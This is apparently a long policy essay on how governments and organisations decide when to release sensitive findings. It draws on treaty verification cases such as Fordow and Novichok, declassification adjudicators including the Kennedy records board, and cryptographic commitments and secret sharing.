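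As a partial answer, Project Zero began in 2025 to announce that a flaw existed within a week of reporting it, while withholding anything that would help an attacker find it. The team described this as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", according to CyberScoop. In its December warning, the NSA similarly told organisations what to install but not what the AI companies had found. Two members of Congress had already asked for a classified briefing on AI and encryption, hours before Anthropic published its lattice papers.

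An alert has to be specific enough to act on, but the same detail helps attackers find the flaw. An alert about "two critical flaws in PHP" narrows their search to one program whose code anyone can read, whereas "upgrade your encryption" reveals very little. Alerts are therefore safest when defenders can protect themselves without knowing the flaw, by switching to another algorithm or taking a service offline. If only the software's maker can protect users, a private report with a firm deadline usually does more good than a public alert.

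## Release when a treaty or a suspected breach calls for it

A government that suspects another state of breaking a treaty also has to decide how much detail to reveal. The suspected breach might be a secret uranium plant, a bomb test or the use of a banned poison. The evidence might be a satellite photograph, a tremor recorded by seismometers, traces of radioactive gas in the air or a chemical analysis of a blood sample. The government may want to release this evidence to prove the breach, or to show sceptical legislators that it could detect cheating under a treaty they have yet to approve.

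### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson say a disclosure dilemma arises when sharing information would help enforce an agreement but would also let others change their behaviour in harmful ways. If a government publishes an intercepted phone call, the target changes its phones. If it publishes a photograph of a hidden plant, the owner can move or cover the plant. Leaving out the details that reveal the method often doesn't help, because the evidence may not be convincing without them.

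The release of American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 won President Kennedy support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. But the director of the CIA wrote in March 1963 that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

There is no dilemma if disclosure would achieve little, or if the target cannot adapt or already knows the method.

A government may also keep quiet to protect the treaty itself. In *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that news of one breach can cause others, either because states conclude that cheating is common or because a neighbour feels threatened and arms itself. *Spotlight* (2014), an early presentation of the study, examined 13 nuclear programmes that American intelligence had identified before their owners openly demonstrated a weapon. The published study found that American leaders hid a programme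 when they thought it was irreversible and likely to provoke imitators, and otherwise shared what they knew. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a silent government is protecting a spy or a treaty.

### Giving the evidence to inspectors

One solution is to give the evidence to an international body that can act on it without publishing it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tested this idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to PoliSciData, they found that states shared more intelligence once the IAEA could protect it better, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

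The cause is hard to isolate. The IAEA began relying more on outside information after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from them (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). That discovery also gave governments a new reason to share information.

The arrangement has risks for both sides. Citing a leaked graph, the Carnegie Endowment warned that poor handling or vetting of such material could badly damage the IAEA's credibility. The state that holds the intelligence also chooses which suspects to report. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, nevertheless judged intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements.

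### When monitoring reveals too much

The same problem can prevent a treaty from being signed at all. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one that might arm secretly and one that monitors it. The monitor must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, their condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

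Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race, G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

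With invented values of S = 20, G = 60 and k = 1, the monitor needs a 17 per cent chance of detecting a secret effort that has a 10 per cent chance of success. The required chance of detection rises to 60 per cent if the effort has a 25 per cent chance of success.

Inspectors can raise τ, but they also see things that would help their government in a war. Above some level of access, the monitor would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the agreement. If that level gives a 50 per cent chance of detection, a treaty is possible in the first example but not in the second.

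Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on historical negotiations. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and security, the two sides would have avoided the 2003 war. That is a strong claim, because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied American officials and that Saddam, who planned to restart the programmes after sanctions ended, would have accepted permanent inspection.

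The account of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is more persuasive because the negotiators reached agreement after changing the inspections. The United States first demanded access to any site at any time, then realised that it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

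### Admitting to spy satellites

Satellites let the superpowers check some arms limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why the SALT I talks produced limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. The American government still treated the existence of its satellites as secret. Richelson writes in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* (2007) that President Kennedy had feared the Soviet Union would interfere with the satellites if the United States admitted to spying from space. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had its own satellites, and anyone who followed the subject knew about both programmes.

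In June 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed publicly acknowledging the reconnaissance satellites, so that the public would believe the government could check Soviet compliance. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, rejected the idea. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, supported full disclosure to the people responsible for ratification but no public statement.

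The government again considered whether to acknowledge the satellites in 1978, when the Carter administration expected a hard fight over SALT II. A September memorandum to the director of central intelligence, the Office of Performance Evaluation and Improvement's *Meeting of the SPRC on Declassification* (1978), set out the arguments for and against. Acknowledging the satellites might help officials defend the treaty and would make them more credible. But it would invite further questions, could not be undone, and might persuade few people unless the government released photographs too. A spy trial due to start on 30 October might also force the government to acknowledge the satellites, which would reduce the benefit of doing so voluntarily.

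The office recommended more planning. Carter approved the disclosure on 21 September anyway and announced it in a speech on 1 October, after American diplomats had told the Soviet Union and allies. He released no photographs. The National Reconnaissance Office, the satellite agency, reminded its staff in *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) that even its own existence remained secret.

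Six weeks later, the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978) recorded no adverse reaction from Congress, Moscow or the allies, so the feared harm had been exaggerated. The hoped-for benefit had been exaggerated too, since the public still doubted that the government could verify SALT II.

The photographs came out much later. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12951* (1995) set a date rule for the early Corona, Argon and Lanyard satellites, requiring the release of all their images within 18 months. It required periodic review of images from other systems, with a five-year deadline for obsolete systems that photographed broad areas on film. The director of central intelligence would decide which other systems were obsolete and set the timetable for reviewing their images.

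Under this order, obsolescence triggers only a review, and the same official decides both whether a system is obsolete and whether to release its images. Hernandez reported at the time that the government had no plan to release current images automatically after a set number of years. In the National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassification Authority for Select Programmatic Materials* (1997), the agency's director was still asking permission to acknowledge another satellite system.

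### The plant at Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a brief letter that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant. The plant, called Fordow, was in a mountain tunnel near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they had been watching the plant for years.

In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials explained why they had delayed disclosure. An unfinished tunnel could have had several uses, so they had waited until construction made its purpose undeniable. They had also learned that Iran knew the plant had been discovered, and they expected Iran to announce it.

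According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, American leaders had asked during the summer for a finished briefing by the third week of September and meant to use it early in any talks with Iran. Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) questioned this account because nobody had briefed the IAEA until three days after Iran's letter. When a reporter asked whether the three governments would have kept the secret through the talks on 1 October if Iran had not found out, an official declined to speculate. The dates fit either a planned disclosure brought forward or a reaction to Iran's letter.

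The governments released the information in steps:

- **Wednesday 23 September:** President Obama told the Russian president about the plant.
- **Thursday 24 September:** the three intelligence services gave the IAEA a detailed technical briefing in Vienna.
- **Friday 25 September:** the governments announced the plant publicly and shared technical intelligence with Russia, China and Germany.

Inspectors visited in late October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) confirmed that the plant matched the design information from member states and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, though Iran had not installed any. The inspectors could therefore check the three governments' intelligence for themselves.

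The report went first to the IAEA's 35-member board and was closed to the public. The board lifted the restriction on 27 November, but an American institute had already put a copy online, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Iran, Syria* noted. Iran called the documents about its suspected weapons work forgeries, but it could hardly respond to those it had not seen. The IAEA asked the governments that had supplied the documents to let Iran see more of them.

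### Novichok

Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, one of the chemists, revealed the programme in the Russian press in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But its schedules, which list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, did not include the Novichoks.

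Western governments knew more about the Novichok agents than they admitted. German news organisations reported in 2018 that German intelligence had obtained a sample in the 1990s and that Germany had shared its formula with a few allies. A 2009 State Department cable, later published by WikiLeaks, told American diplomats to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's book. The scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, reported before a 2013 conference that they had too little information to say whether the agents existed.

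This silence had a stronger justification than the silence about satellites, because publishing the formula could have helped someone make the poison as well as shown Russia what its rivals had learned. But the silence also kept the agents off the schedules and left the OPCW's experts uninformed.

On 4 March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Eight days later Prime Minister Theresa May named the type of agent in Parliament and said Russia was highly likely to be responsible. Russia denied it. Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples independently, and on 12 April the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it.

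The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the schedules, and Russia made its own proposal. Member states adopted both in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They were the first additions since the convention began. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the new entries did not cover, even though they included whole families of chemicals.

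### Releasing a finding to different audiences

In April 2018 the OPCW released a public summary but put the chemical's name and structure in a classified report for member states. Graded release like this gives different audiences different amounts of detail.

The convention's annex on confidentiality sets the rules. A state can designate information about itself as confidential, and so can the OPCW's director-general if disclosure could damage that state or the convention's work. The OPCW then handles the information at one of three levels: restricted, protected or highly protected. There are broadly three audiences:

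1. **The inspectorate.** Staff see what they need for their work and sign secrecy agreements that continue after they leave.
2. **Member states.** They routinely receive the declarations and general verification results they need to judge whether others are complying.
3. **The public.** It receives general information that the member states' governing bodies have agreed to release, and anything else only with the consent of the state concerned.

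Britain could consent to publication because the samples came from its territory and its patients. If inspectors had collected the evidence in an uncooperative country, that country might have been able to block publication of the details, but member states could still have received what they needed to enforce the convention.

Giving a report to all member states keeps a formula away from most criminals, but it hides nothing from a suspected state that is a member. Russia, for example, was entitled to the classified Salisbury report. A government that wants to protect a spy or a satellite from the suspect therefore has to tell only the inspectorate or choose which other governments to tell. In the Fordow case, the three governments briefed the IAEA first and then shared technical intelligence with Russia, China and Germany.

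### Test-ban data

The dilemma is milder for the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The planned network includes 321 stations that monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the atmosphere, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty lists their locations, so publishing a recording reveals no secret method. The treaty has never entered into force, but a preparatory commission in Vienna runs the network and sends the data to the states that have signed.

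The same instruments detect earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, the member states agreed to try sending data directly to tsunami warning centres. They approved a permanent arrangement in 2006, and Japan signed the first agreement in 2008. The data flow continuously, so nobody has to decide during an earthquake whether it is serious enough to justify release.

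The member states had made no such arrangement for radioactivity when the Fukushima nuclear accident began on 11 March 2011. Their own experts could see the measurements, and a few national institutes published estimates based on them. The commission began sharing the data with the IAEA and the World Health Organization about a week after the accident began, once its members had agreed. Governments had some reason for caution, because air samples can also reveal emissions from a country's ordinary nuclear facilities. But they could have decided whether to share the data before the accident, as they had for tsunamis.

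### Triggers or discretion

| Case | Was the condition written in advance? | Who judged? | Who received what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, 1978 | No | President Carter | The public learned that the satellites existed |
| Early satellite images, 1995 | A date for three systems, review for others | The president, then the intelligence director | The public received the images from the three systems |
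| Fordow, 2009 | No public condition, though officials planned a briefing | The three governments | Inspectors, Russia, China and Germany received technical intelligence, the public an outline |
| Novichok, 2018 | No | Britain, then the OPCW for the chemical's identity | Member states received the structure, the public a summary |
| Tsunami warning | Yes, by standing agreement | The member states, beforehand | Warning centres receive continuous data |
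| Fukushima, 2011 | No | The member states, during the accident | Two international agencies received radiation data |

None of these disclosures meets the full definition of a release trigger. The tsunami arrangement comes closest, but it releases the data continuously and so needs no trigger. In 1978, 2009 and 2018, governments responded to an event by using discretion they already had. If they had stayed silent, nobody could have shown that they had broken a disclosure rule.

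The treaties do contain triggers, but these bind the suspected state. Under the IAEA's rules, Iran had to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. Iran said in 2007 that it no longer accepted this rule, and the IAEA replied that Iran could not withdraw from it on its own. Only Iran knew when it had made the decision. It said the project started in the second half of 2007, while other governments alleged that design work had begun in 2006.

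The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly gives a state ten days to answer another member's formal request to clear up a suspicion. Russia complained that May had demanded an answer by the end of the next day instead of using this procedure. However, a guilty state can meet the ten-day deadline with a denial, so the trigger guarantees a reply but may not lead to the finding's release.

Governments that hold intelligence have good reasons not to bind themselves in the same way. If a government publicly promised to reveal any secret plant once its analysts were certain, a suspect could infer from continued silence that they were not yet certain. A promise to brief only the inspectorate would give away less. American officials said they had reached high confidence about Fordow's purpose earlier in 2009, so under such a rule the IAEA could have heard about the plant months before Iran's letter.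 But telling the IAEA earlier would have increased the risk of a leak while the three governments were still preparing their case.

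## Who decides that the condition has been met

Every release trigger needs an adjudicator to decide whether its condition has been met. This could be the agency that classified the finding, an interagency panel, a board of outsiders, a legislature, or an international body. A good adjudicator knows enough to recognise the event, gains nothing from a wrong answer, and decides promptly. It is hard to find one with all three qualities, because the people who know most about a secret usually work for the organisation that holds it.

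### The Tolman committee

American scientists faced this problem within three months of Hiroshima. On 2 November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked Richard Tolman's committee what the army should release, and the committee reported 15 days later. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed weapons papers under the resulting system, quotes the report at length in a 1950 article.

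The committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could contribute to American security in the long term. It accepted that close control was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years. But it thought such control would weaken the country disastrously after perhaps twenty years, and that the greatest strength would then come from "a completely free and open development of science". How much to release therefore depended on a forecast of war, and physicists were no better able than anyone else to make one.

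In weighing whether to release individual topics, the committee leaned toward release if outsiders already knew most of the information, could work it out from theory or a minor experiment, or could use it to advance American science and technology. It leaned toward secrecy if release would weaken the country's military or international position. The committee then sorted the project's knowledge into three groups.

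| Group | Examples | When to release | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, medical research | Immediately | Project reviewers |
| II | Nuclear properties of critical isotopes, operation of production plants, theories of weapon efficiency | On a date that depends on "the trend of international events" | Project reviewers |
| III | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures | After "a real reduction in the threat of atomic warfare" | Not stated |

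The committee set a condition for releasing Group III without naming anyone to decide whether it had been met. It wanted to leave national military policy to the president and Congress, but it did not explain how anyone would establish that the threat had fallen. Manley wrote five years later that the procedure was still obscure. When Senator McMahon proposed discussing whether to release stockpile figures, a remark by the president quickly ended the matter.

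The process for the other groups worked better. A laboratory director certified that a paper complied with a secret guide, a scientist from one of the main laboratories checked it, and a central office released it. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, Groves cleared the scheme with President Truman in early March 1946, and his four senior reviewers declassified about 500 documents by the end of the year. Many scientists outside the project thought this insignificant.

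The committee had also recommended declassifying some whole fields at once, but the Atomic Energy Commission did not officially recognise unclassified areas of research until September 1948. Manley blames the delay on a postwar panic about anything connected with the atom. The Commission then let the officials in charge of its laboratories release papers in those areas themselves, and about 60 per cent of the 1,250 papers declassified in 1949 bypassed the central office.

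A general article on the hydrogen bomb could go through a much longer review. In Manley's invented example, ten offices and divisions of the Commission comment on the article, then the commissioners, a congressional committee, the Defense and State Departments, and finally the president. The scientists could decide quickly because they were checking a paper against a list of topics, while the officials were judging whether publication was wise.

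### The agency that holds the secret

The Energy Department now judges most nuclear secrets by itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its Director of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data, and its Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to declassify it. Both weigh the same seven criteria. These include how widely known the information is, how dangerous it is, how useful it is to the public, whether publishing it would harm foreign relations, and whether publishing it would make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable.

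None of the criteria requires officials to determine whether a stated event has happened. A treaty or a foreign discovery could change the balance, but officials would still have to weigh the other factors. They are not allowed to keep nuclear information secret to hide inefficiency, restrain competition or delay the release of facts that bear only on public health or the environment.

Anyone may propose in writing that the department declassify information, but the proposal must describe the information, which is difficult for someone who has never seen it. The regulation sets no deadline for a reply. People with access to the information may also formally challenge its classification, and agencies may not punish them for doing so. The agency must give an initial response within 60 days. A challenger who finds the response unsatisfactory, or has received none within 180 days, may appeal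 to the Director of Classification. The last appeal goes to the official who decides on declassification, so the case never leaves the department.

Information that mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, confusingly called Formerly Restricted Data, remains secret until the Energy and Defense Departments both agree to release it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Secrecy Policy Relaxed, a Bit* reported that the government long kept secret even the fact that a retired weapon had once been at a since-closed American site. Reviewers kept finding this fact in old files, and each discovery delayed the release of other material.

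The Defense Department eventually declassified the whole category. Reviewers can now apply a rule with two conditions, that the weapon has been retired and that the site has closed. They can look up both without making a new judgment about danger. This is probably the best kind of condition to leave to the holder, because an outsider could catch a wrong answer.

### A panel of agencies

A different body, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, adjudicates national security information other than nuclear data. President Clinton created it in 1995. When *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) described the panel, its members came from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Archives and the National Security Council.

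The panel's most important job is to decide which records may stay secret beyond 25 years. The Information Security Oversight Office explained in its September 2025 notice that an agency that wants an exemption must tell the panel at least one year in advance. The agency must describe the information in detail, explain why it should stay secret, and propose a date or an independently verifiable event for its release. The panel can refuse the exemption or order an earlier date. The agency head may then appeal to the president, and the information stays classified while the appeal is pending.

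According to the National Archives, records are automatically declassified unless the panel approves an exemption. An agency that wants more secrecy therefore has to request an exemption and persuade people outside the agency to grant it. This is better than leaving the agency to judge alone, but most of the panel's members work for organisations that keep secrets themselves and may want similar exemptions later.

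Under the 2025 notice, an exemption can also cover records that do not yet exist. The panel may extend secrecy from 25 years to 50. An agency can then write the exemption into the guide its staff use to mark new documents, so a document written today may start with a 50-year term. The agency must notify the panel beforehand and get its approval, and the information must still be in active use. The agency does not need the panel's approval for the identities of human sources or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

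The panel examines the proposed event in advance, but the notice assigns nobody to decide later whether it has happened. The wording therefore matters a great deal, and older exemptions show how badly it can be written. David obtained the terms that the White House approved in 1998 for the National Reconnaissance Office. Of the agency's 54 permanent series of files, 19 would stay secret for 50 years or until the president or the director of central intelligence authorised a review, so the alternative to the date was a decision by the people keeping the secret.

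The panel also hears appeals from members of the public who have asked for particular documents. If an agency has not fully answered within a year, the requester may go straight to the panel. This is slow, but it gives outsiders another option when an agency doesn't respond. David notes that the requester can't challenge the panel's decision in court.

### An outside board for the Kennedy records

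The most explicit American example of releasing information after a specified event is the *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992*, which created a five-member board to decide which assassination records the government could still withhold. The president chose the members, with the Senate's consent, after considering names from associations of historians, archivists and lawyers. Members could not be current government employees or have worked on an earlier investigation of the assassination. The president could remove them only for cause, and a removed member could challenge the decision in court.

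The board had security clearances and could order agencies to hand over records. It had to release a record unless there was clear and convincing evidence that one of the Act's grounds for postponement applied. For each postponement, the board had to recommend a time for release or "a specified occurrence following which the material may be appropriately disclosed to the public".

The president could overrule the board on executive branch records, but had to do so personally, within 30 days and with unclassified written reasons. The Act also required all remaining records to be released by 26 October 2017, 25 years after it became law, unless the president certified that release would do identifiable harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest.

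The board worked from 1994 to 1998 and released roughly four million pages, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2023* (2023). The foundation, which runs an archive of assassination records, has sued the government over them, so its interpretations are those of a campaigner. Tens of thousands of the released documents still had some text blacked out. In practice, the date seems to have mattered more than any event. The board's final report called for the remaining text to be released 25 years after the Act, as the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2026* (2026) notes.

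By 2017 the board had been closed for 19 years. The Act had left periodic review to the originating agencies and the Archivist of the United States, so no independent body remained to decide whether an occurrence had taken place. President Trump and then President Biden repeatedly certified that some records should stay secret. Biden also ordered a year of intensive review, in which agencies found they could release in full more than 70 per cent of almost 16,000 redacted records (Federal Register, 2022). Much of that information was about 60 years old, though some of it may have become harmless only recently.

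### The transparency plans

Agencies that wanted still more time had to write "transparency plans". According to the National Archives' *Agency Postponement Documentation*, they had to give an expected release date for each record or, if that was impossible, a date for the next review. Biden's June 2023 memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Certification Regarding Disclosure of Information in Certain Records Related to the Assassination* (2023), went further by describing "event-based or circumstance-based conditions that will trigger the public disclosure" of the remaining text. The National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, would apply those conditions.

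This looks like a full system of release triggers, with written conditions and an office to apply them. But the same memorandum directed the center to use the plans "to conduct future reviews", which is a weaker promise. The conditions themselves varied a good deal:

- **Sources and methods.** Most of the records in the Defense Department's plan would wait until the National Security Agency determined that a source or method was no longer in use and that release would do no harm. An inspector could check the first half. The second half lets the agency refuse anyway.
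- **Foreign partners.** Other Defense records would wait for the formal end of a partnership or for a partner to leave an international organisation. Outsiders could usually see this happen, but it might never happen. The foundation argues that some records would have to wait for NATO itself to dissolve.
- **Risk assessment.** The State Department would release its records when it had completed an assessment that found very little likelihood of harm. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2025* (2025) quotes this condition and doubts that it would be met soon.

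The plans took effect on 1 July 2023. In the next eighteen months the National Archives released one batch of Kennedy documents, 21 files with very modest changes. About 2,500 documents still had redactions at the start of 2025. Eighteen months is too short to show that the conditions would have failed, since alliances and spying methods can last for decades.

President Trump then used his discretion to order the records' release on 23 January 2025, in *Declassification of Records Concerning the Assassinations of President John F. Kennedy* (Federal Register, 2025). On 18 March the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to hand over every record without redactions, according to ODNI's *Previously-Classified President John F. Kennedy Assassination Collection Records Now Released*. By the following January the National Archives had posted about 2,700 documents, and the foundation considered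 the transparency plans effectively moot. It knew of only a small handful of posted files that still had redactions in April 2026.

The newly opened text gives a rare chance to check the agencies' judgement. The CIA had withheld more than a page of a 1961 memorandum in which White House aide Arthur Schlesinger complained about the agency's influence inside American embassies. It had also released an FBI memorandum with redactions in 2018, 2022 and 2023, although its own copy had been fully public since 1998. The foundation chose these examples because they look bad, and other redactions did conceal the names of sources. The examples still suggest that an agency left to apply its own conditions will protect its reputation or lose track of what it has already released.

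### Legislatures and international bodies

Congress had the same role for atomic secrets under the 1946 Act, and it never declared that effective safeguards existed. A legislature is independent of the agency that holds the secret, but it relies on that agency for information and can avoid a decision indefinitely by not voting.

International inspectors have been much faster when asked a factual question. In 2018 the chemical weapons inspectorate confirmed the identity of the Salisbury poison about a month after Britain named it. Nuclear inspectors visited the plant at Fordow about a month after its existence became public. Neither group had to decide whether publication was wise, and neither could have ordered a government to release its intelligence.

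| Adjudicator | Knowledge | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originating agency | Best, and often sees the event first | Weakest | Can act at once, but outsiders can't make it |
| Interagency panel | Good on secrecy, relies on the agency for technical detail | Partial | A year's notice for exemptions |
| Outside board | Good if it has clearances, staff and access | Strong, though a president may overrule it | About four million pages in four years, then it closed |
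| Legislature | Depends on what officials tell it | Strong towards the agency, weak towards foreign states | No decision in eighty years |
| International inspectorate | Good on facts it can inspect | Strong, unless member states can block it | About a month in two cases |

It is probably best for the agency's experts, who understand the finding, to write a narrow condition and for an independent body to decide whether it has been met. If it has, the finding should be released unless a named senior official objects by a deadline and gives public reasons. The independent body has to last at least as long as the secret. The 1992 Act came close to this arrangement, but Congress made the board short-lived and gave it conditions that might take decades to occur.

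### How well reviewers have performed

Most presidential orders since the 1950s have required officials to mark secrets with a date or event for their release. The Moynihan Commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, part of a 1997 report on government secrecy, found that this requirement had little apparent effect on how long information stayed secret. Many officials said they would need a "crystal ball" to choose a date or event. They also had little training, and superiors rarely enforced the rule.

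President Reagan's 1982 order made the marking optional. Officials could instead write that their own agency would decide later, without setting any condition for it to judge. By 1992 they had done this on 95 per cent of newly classified documents.

Even when officials set a declassification date, it could pass without anyone acting. David found a 1963 study of military radio needs in the Pacific that should have become public in 1975. It stayed classified for some twenty years more, until a review under Clinton's 1995 order.

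No published study appears to compare rules based on events with rules based on dates. The Moynihan Commission treats the two together, and agencies report page counts without recording what ended the secrecy of each page. The record therefore doesn't show how often a stated event occurred, how long officials took to notice it, or whether dates worked better. The evidence is about how people review secrets, and it is relevant to triggers only because people would have to apply them.

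Agencies clearly review more records when they are required to. David reports that they declassified over 100 million pages from 1980 to 1982, when President Carter's order required them to review old files. Under Reagan's order, which dropped the requirement for every agency except the National Archives, they declassified fewer than 100 million in fourteen years. After Clinton threatened automatic release, agencies reviewed 1.5 billion pages between 1995 and 2005 and declassified 1.1 billion of them. When the postponed deadline arrived at the end of 2006, the only records known to have been released without review were 270 million pages from the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

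Reviewers have been cautious even when told to hurry. Clinton expected agencies to sample many files, but nearly all agencies read every line. Most then withheld a whole document if it contained a single exempt word. The CIA blacked out the sensitive passages instead, and released 30 million of the nearly 97 million pages it reviewed between 1995 and 2006. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Foresees Reduced Declassification, New Loopholes*, the agency then said that the cost was pushing it towards withholding whole documents too.

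The Moynihan Commission reported that line-by-line review could cost a dollar or more per page, compared with about seven cents for reliable sampling. A document that mentions several agencies' secrets also needs approval from each of them. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it had to refer 90 per cent of its material to other agencies, which had no deadline for responding. A trigger for a finding shared by several agencies would face the same delays unless one adjudicator could decide for all of them.

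Reviewers are cautious because they may be blamed for releasing something dangerous but are rarely blamed for withholding something harmless. The Moynihan Commission nevertheless described a bulk release of 40 million pages in 1994 with no sign that anything sensitive had been disclosed. Archivists had first identified the sensitive groups of files and withheld them.

### Re-review after 1998

Energy Department staff worried that bulk releases of other agencies' files had included nuclear weapons data that nobody had marked or recognised. In October 1998 Congress passed the Kyl–Lott amendment, which authorised the department to search released files for such data and remove it.

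The department also had to check newly declassified records before readers could see them. David reports that by 2007, 450 million "declassified" pages were waiting at the National Archives' main research building for this check and for ordinary processing. A finding could be delayed in the same way even after its trigger condition had been correctly judged to be met.

In a separate programme that Congress had not authorised, at least six agencies secretly searched the open shelves from 1999 for papers they thought other agencies had released by mistake, according to Aid's *Declassification in Reverse*. The National Archives had no power to refuse. Between 2001 and early 2006 the searchers read 6.1 million pages closely and withdrew about 55,500, or 0.9 per cent. The State Department had released most of the withdrawn documents without consulting the CIA and other agencies whose information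 they contained.

That percentage roughly shows how often cautious agencies believed a release had been wrong, but the true rate of harmful mistakes was probably much lower. Of 15 withdrawn documents that Aid describes, eight were already in official histories or a public CIA database. One was about a failed scheme to drop leaflets over eastern Europe from balloons. Aid writes that the open shelves still held technical papers on chemical and biological weapons and instructions for making explosives, which the searchers could have been looking for instead.

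## Sealing a finding so that its holder cannot alter or block release

During the Second World War, James Chadwick and two colleagues gave the Royal Society papers on nuclear fission that they thought too sensitive to print. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, who had worked with Joliot in Paris before escaping to England, had done much of the research. According to the Royal Society's catalogue, the depositors asked it to keep the papers sealed and intended them for eventual publication in its *Proceedings*. The Royal Society's *nuclear secrets* (2018) records that they stayed locked away until 31 May 2007, when the physicist Brian Cox broke the wax seals to mark an anniversary. History News Network's *70 year-old nuclear reactor instructions revealed* reported that the archivists had only recently come across the envelopes. The seals protected the papers from tampering but did not ensure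 their publication, even long after nuclear reactors had become common.

Modern cryptography offers better seals, which let a holder prove that it has not altered a finding and give up the power to block its release. But no calculation can detect that a treaty has entered into force or that inspectors have found a hidden plant, so somebody still has to attest to events like these.

### Commitments

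A cryptographic hash function is a public calculation that turns any document into a short, fixed-length string, often 256 bits, that serves as its fingerprint. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the document or find two documents that share a fingerprint. A holder can therefore publish the fingerprint now and the document years later, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the text hasn't changed. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Anthropic used commitments for its withheld reports on the flaws that Claude Mythos found.

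A bare fingerprint does little to hide a short answer. If the finding is a test score from 0 to 999, an outsider can compute the fingerprints of all 1,000 possible scores in well under a second and see which one matches. Edward Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a similar warning about Social Security numbers on the FTC's blog in 2012. A laptop can hash all billion possible numbers within minutes.

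The remedy is a salt, a long random number. The holder publishes H(score, salt), where H is the hash function, and keeps both the score and the salt secret until the reveal. With a 128-bit salt, the outsider would have to try every score with every possible salt, or about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ combinations. Felten stressed that the salt must stay secret. If the holder published it beside the fingerprint, the outsider would again need only 1,000 guesses.

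A commitment stops the holder from changing the finding, but the holder can still refuse to reveal it or lose the salt. Outsiders can see a refusal, which may embarrass a holder that promised to publish. A dishonest holder could also commit to several results and later open only the most convenient one, so outsiders should insist on a single commitment for each finding. A valid fingerprint also doesn't show that the report is true.

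### Dividing the key among trustees

To give up control of release, the holder can encrypt the document, publish the encrypted text and hand the key to someone else. A single trustee might lose or sell the key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 reveal nothing. The paper starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists on a secret project want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. Ordinary padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's method requires only one share per scientist.

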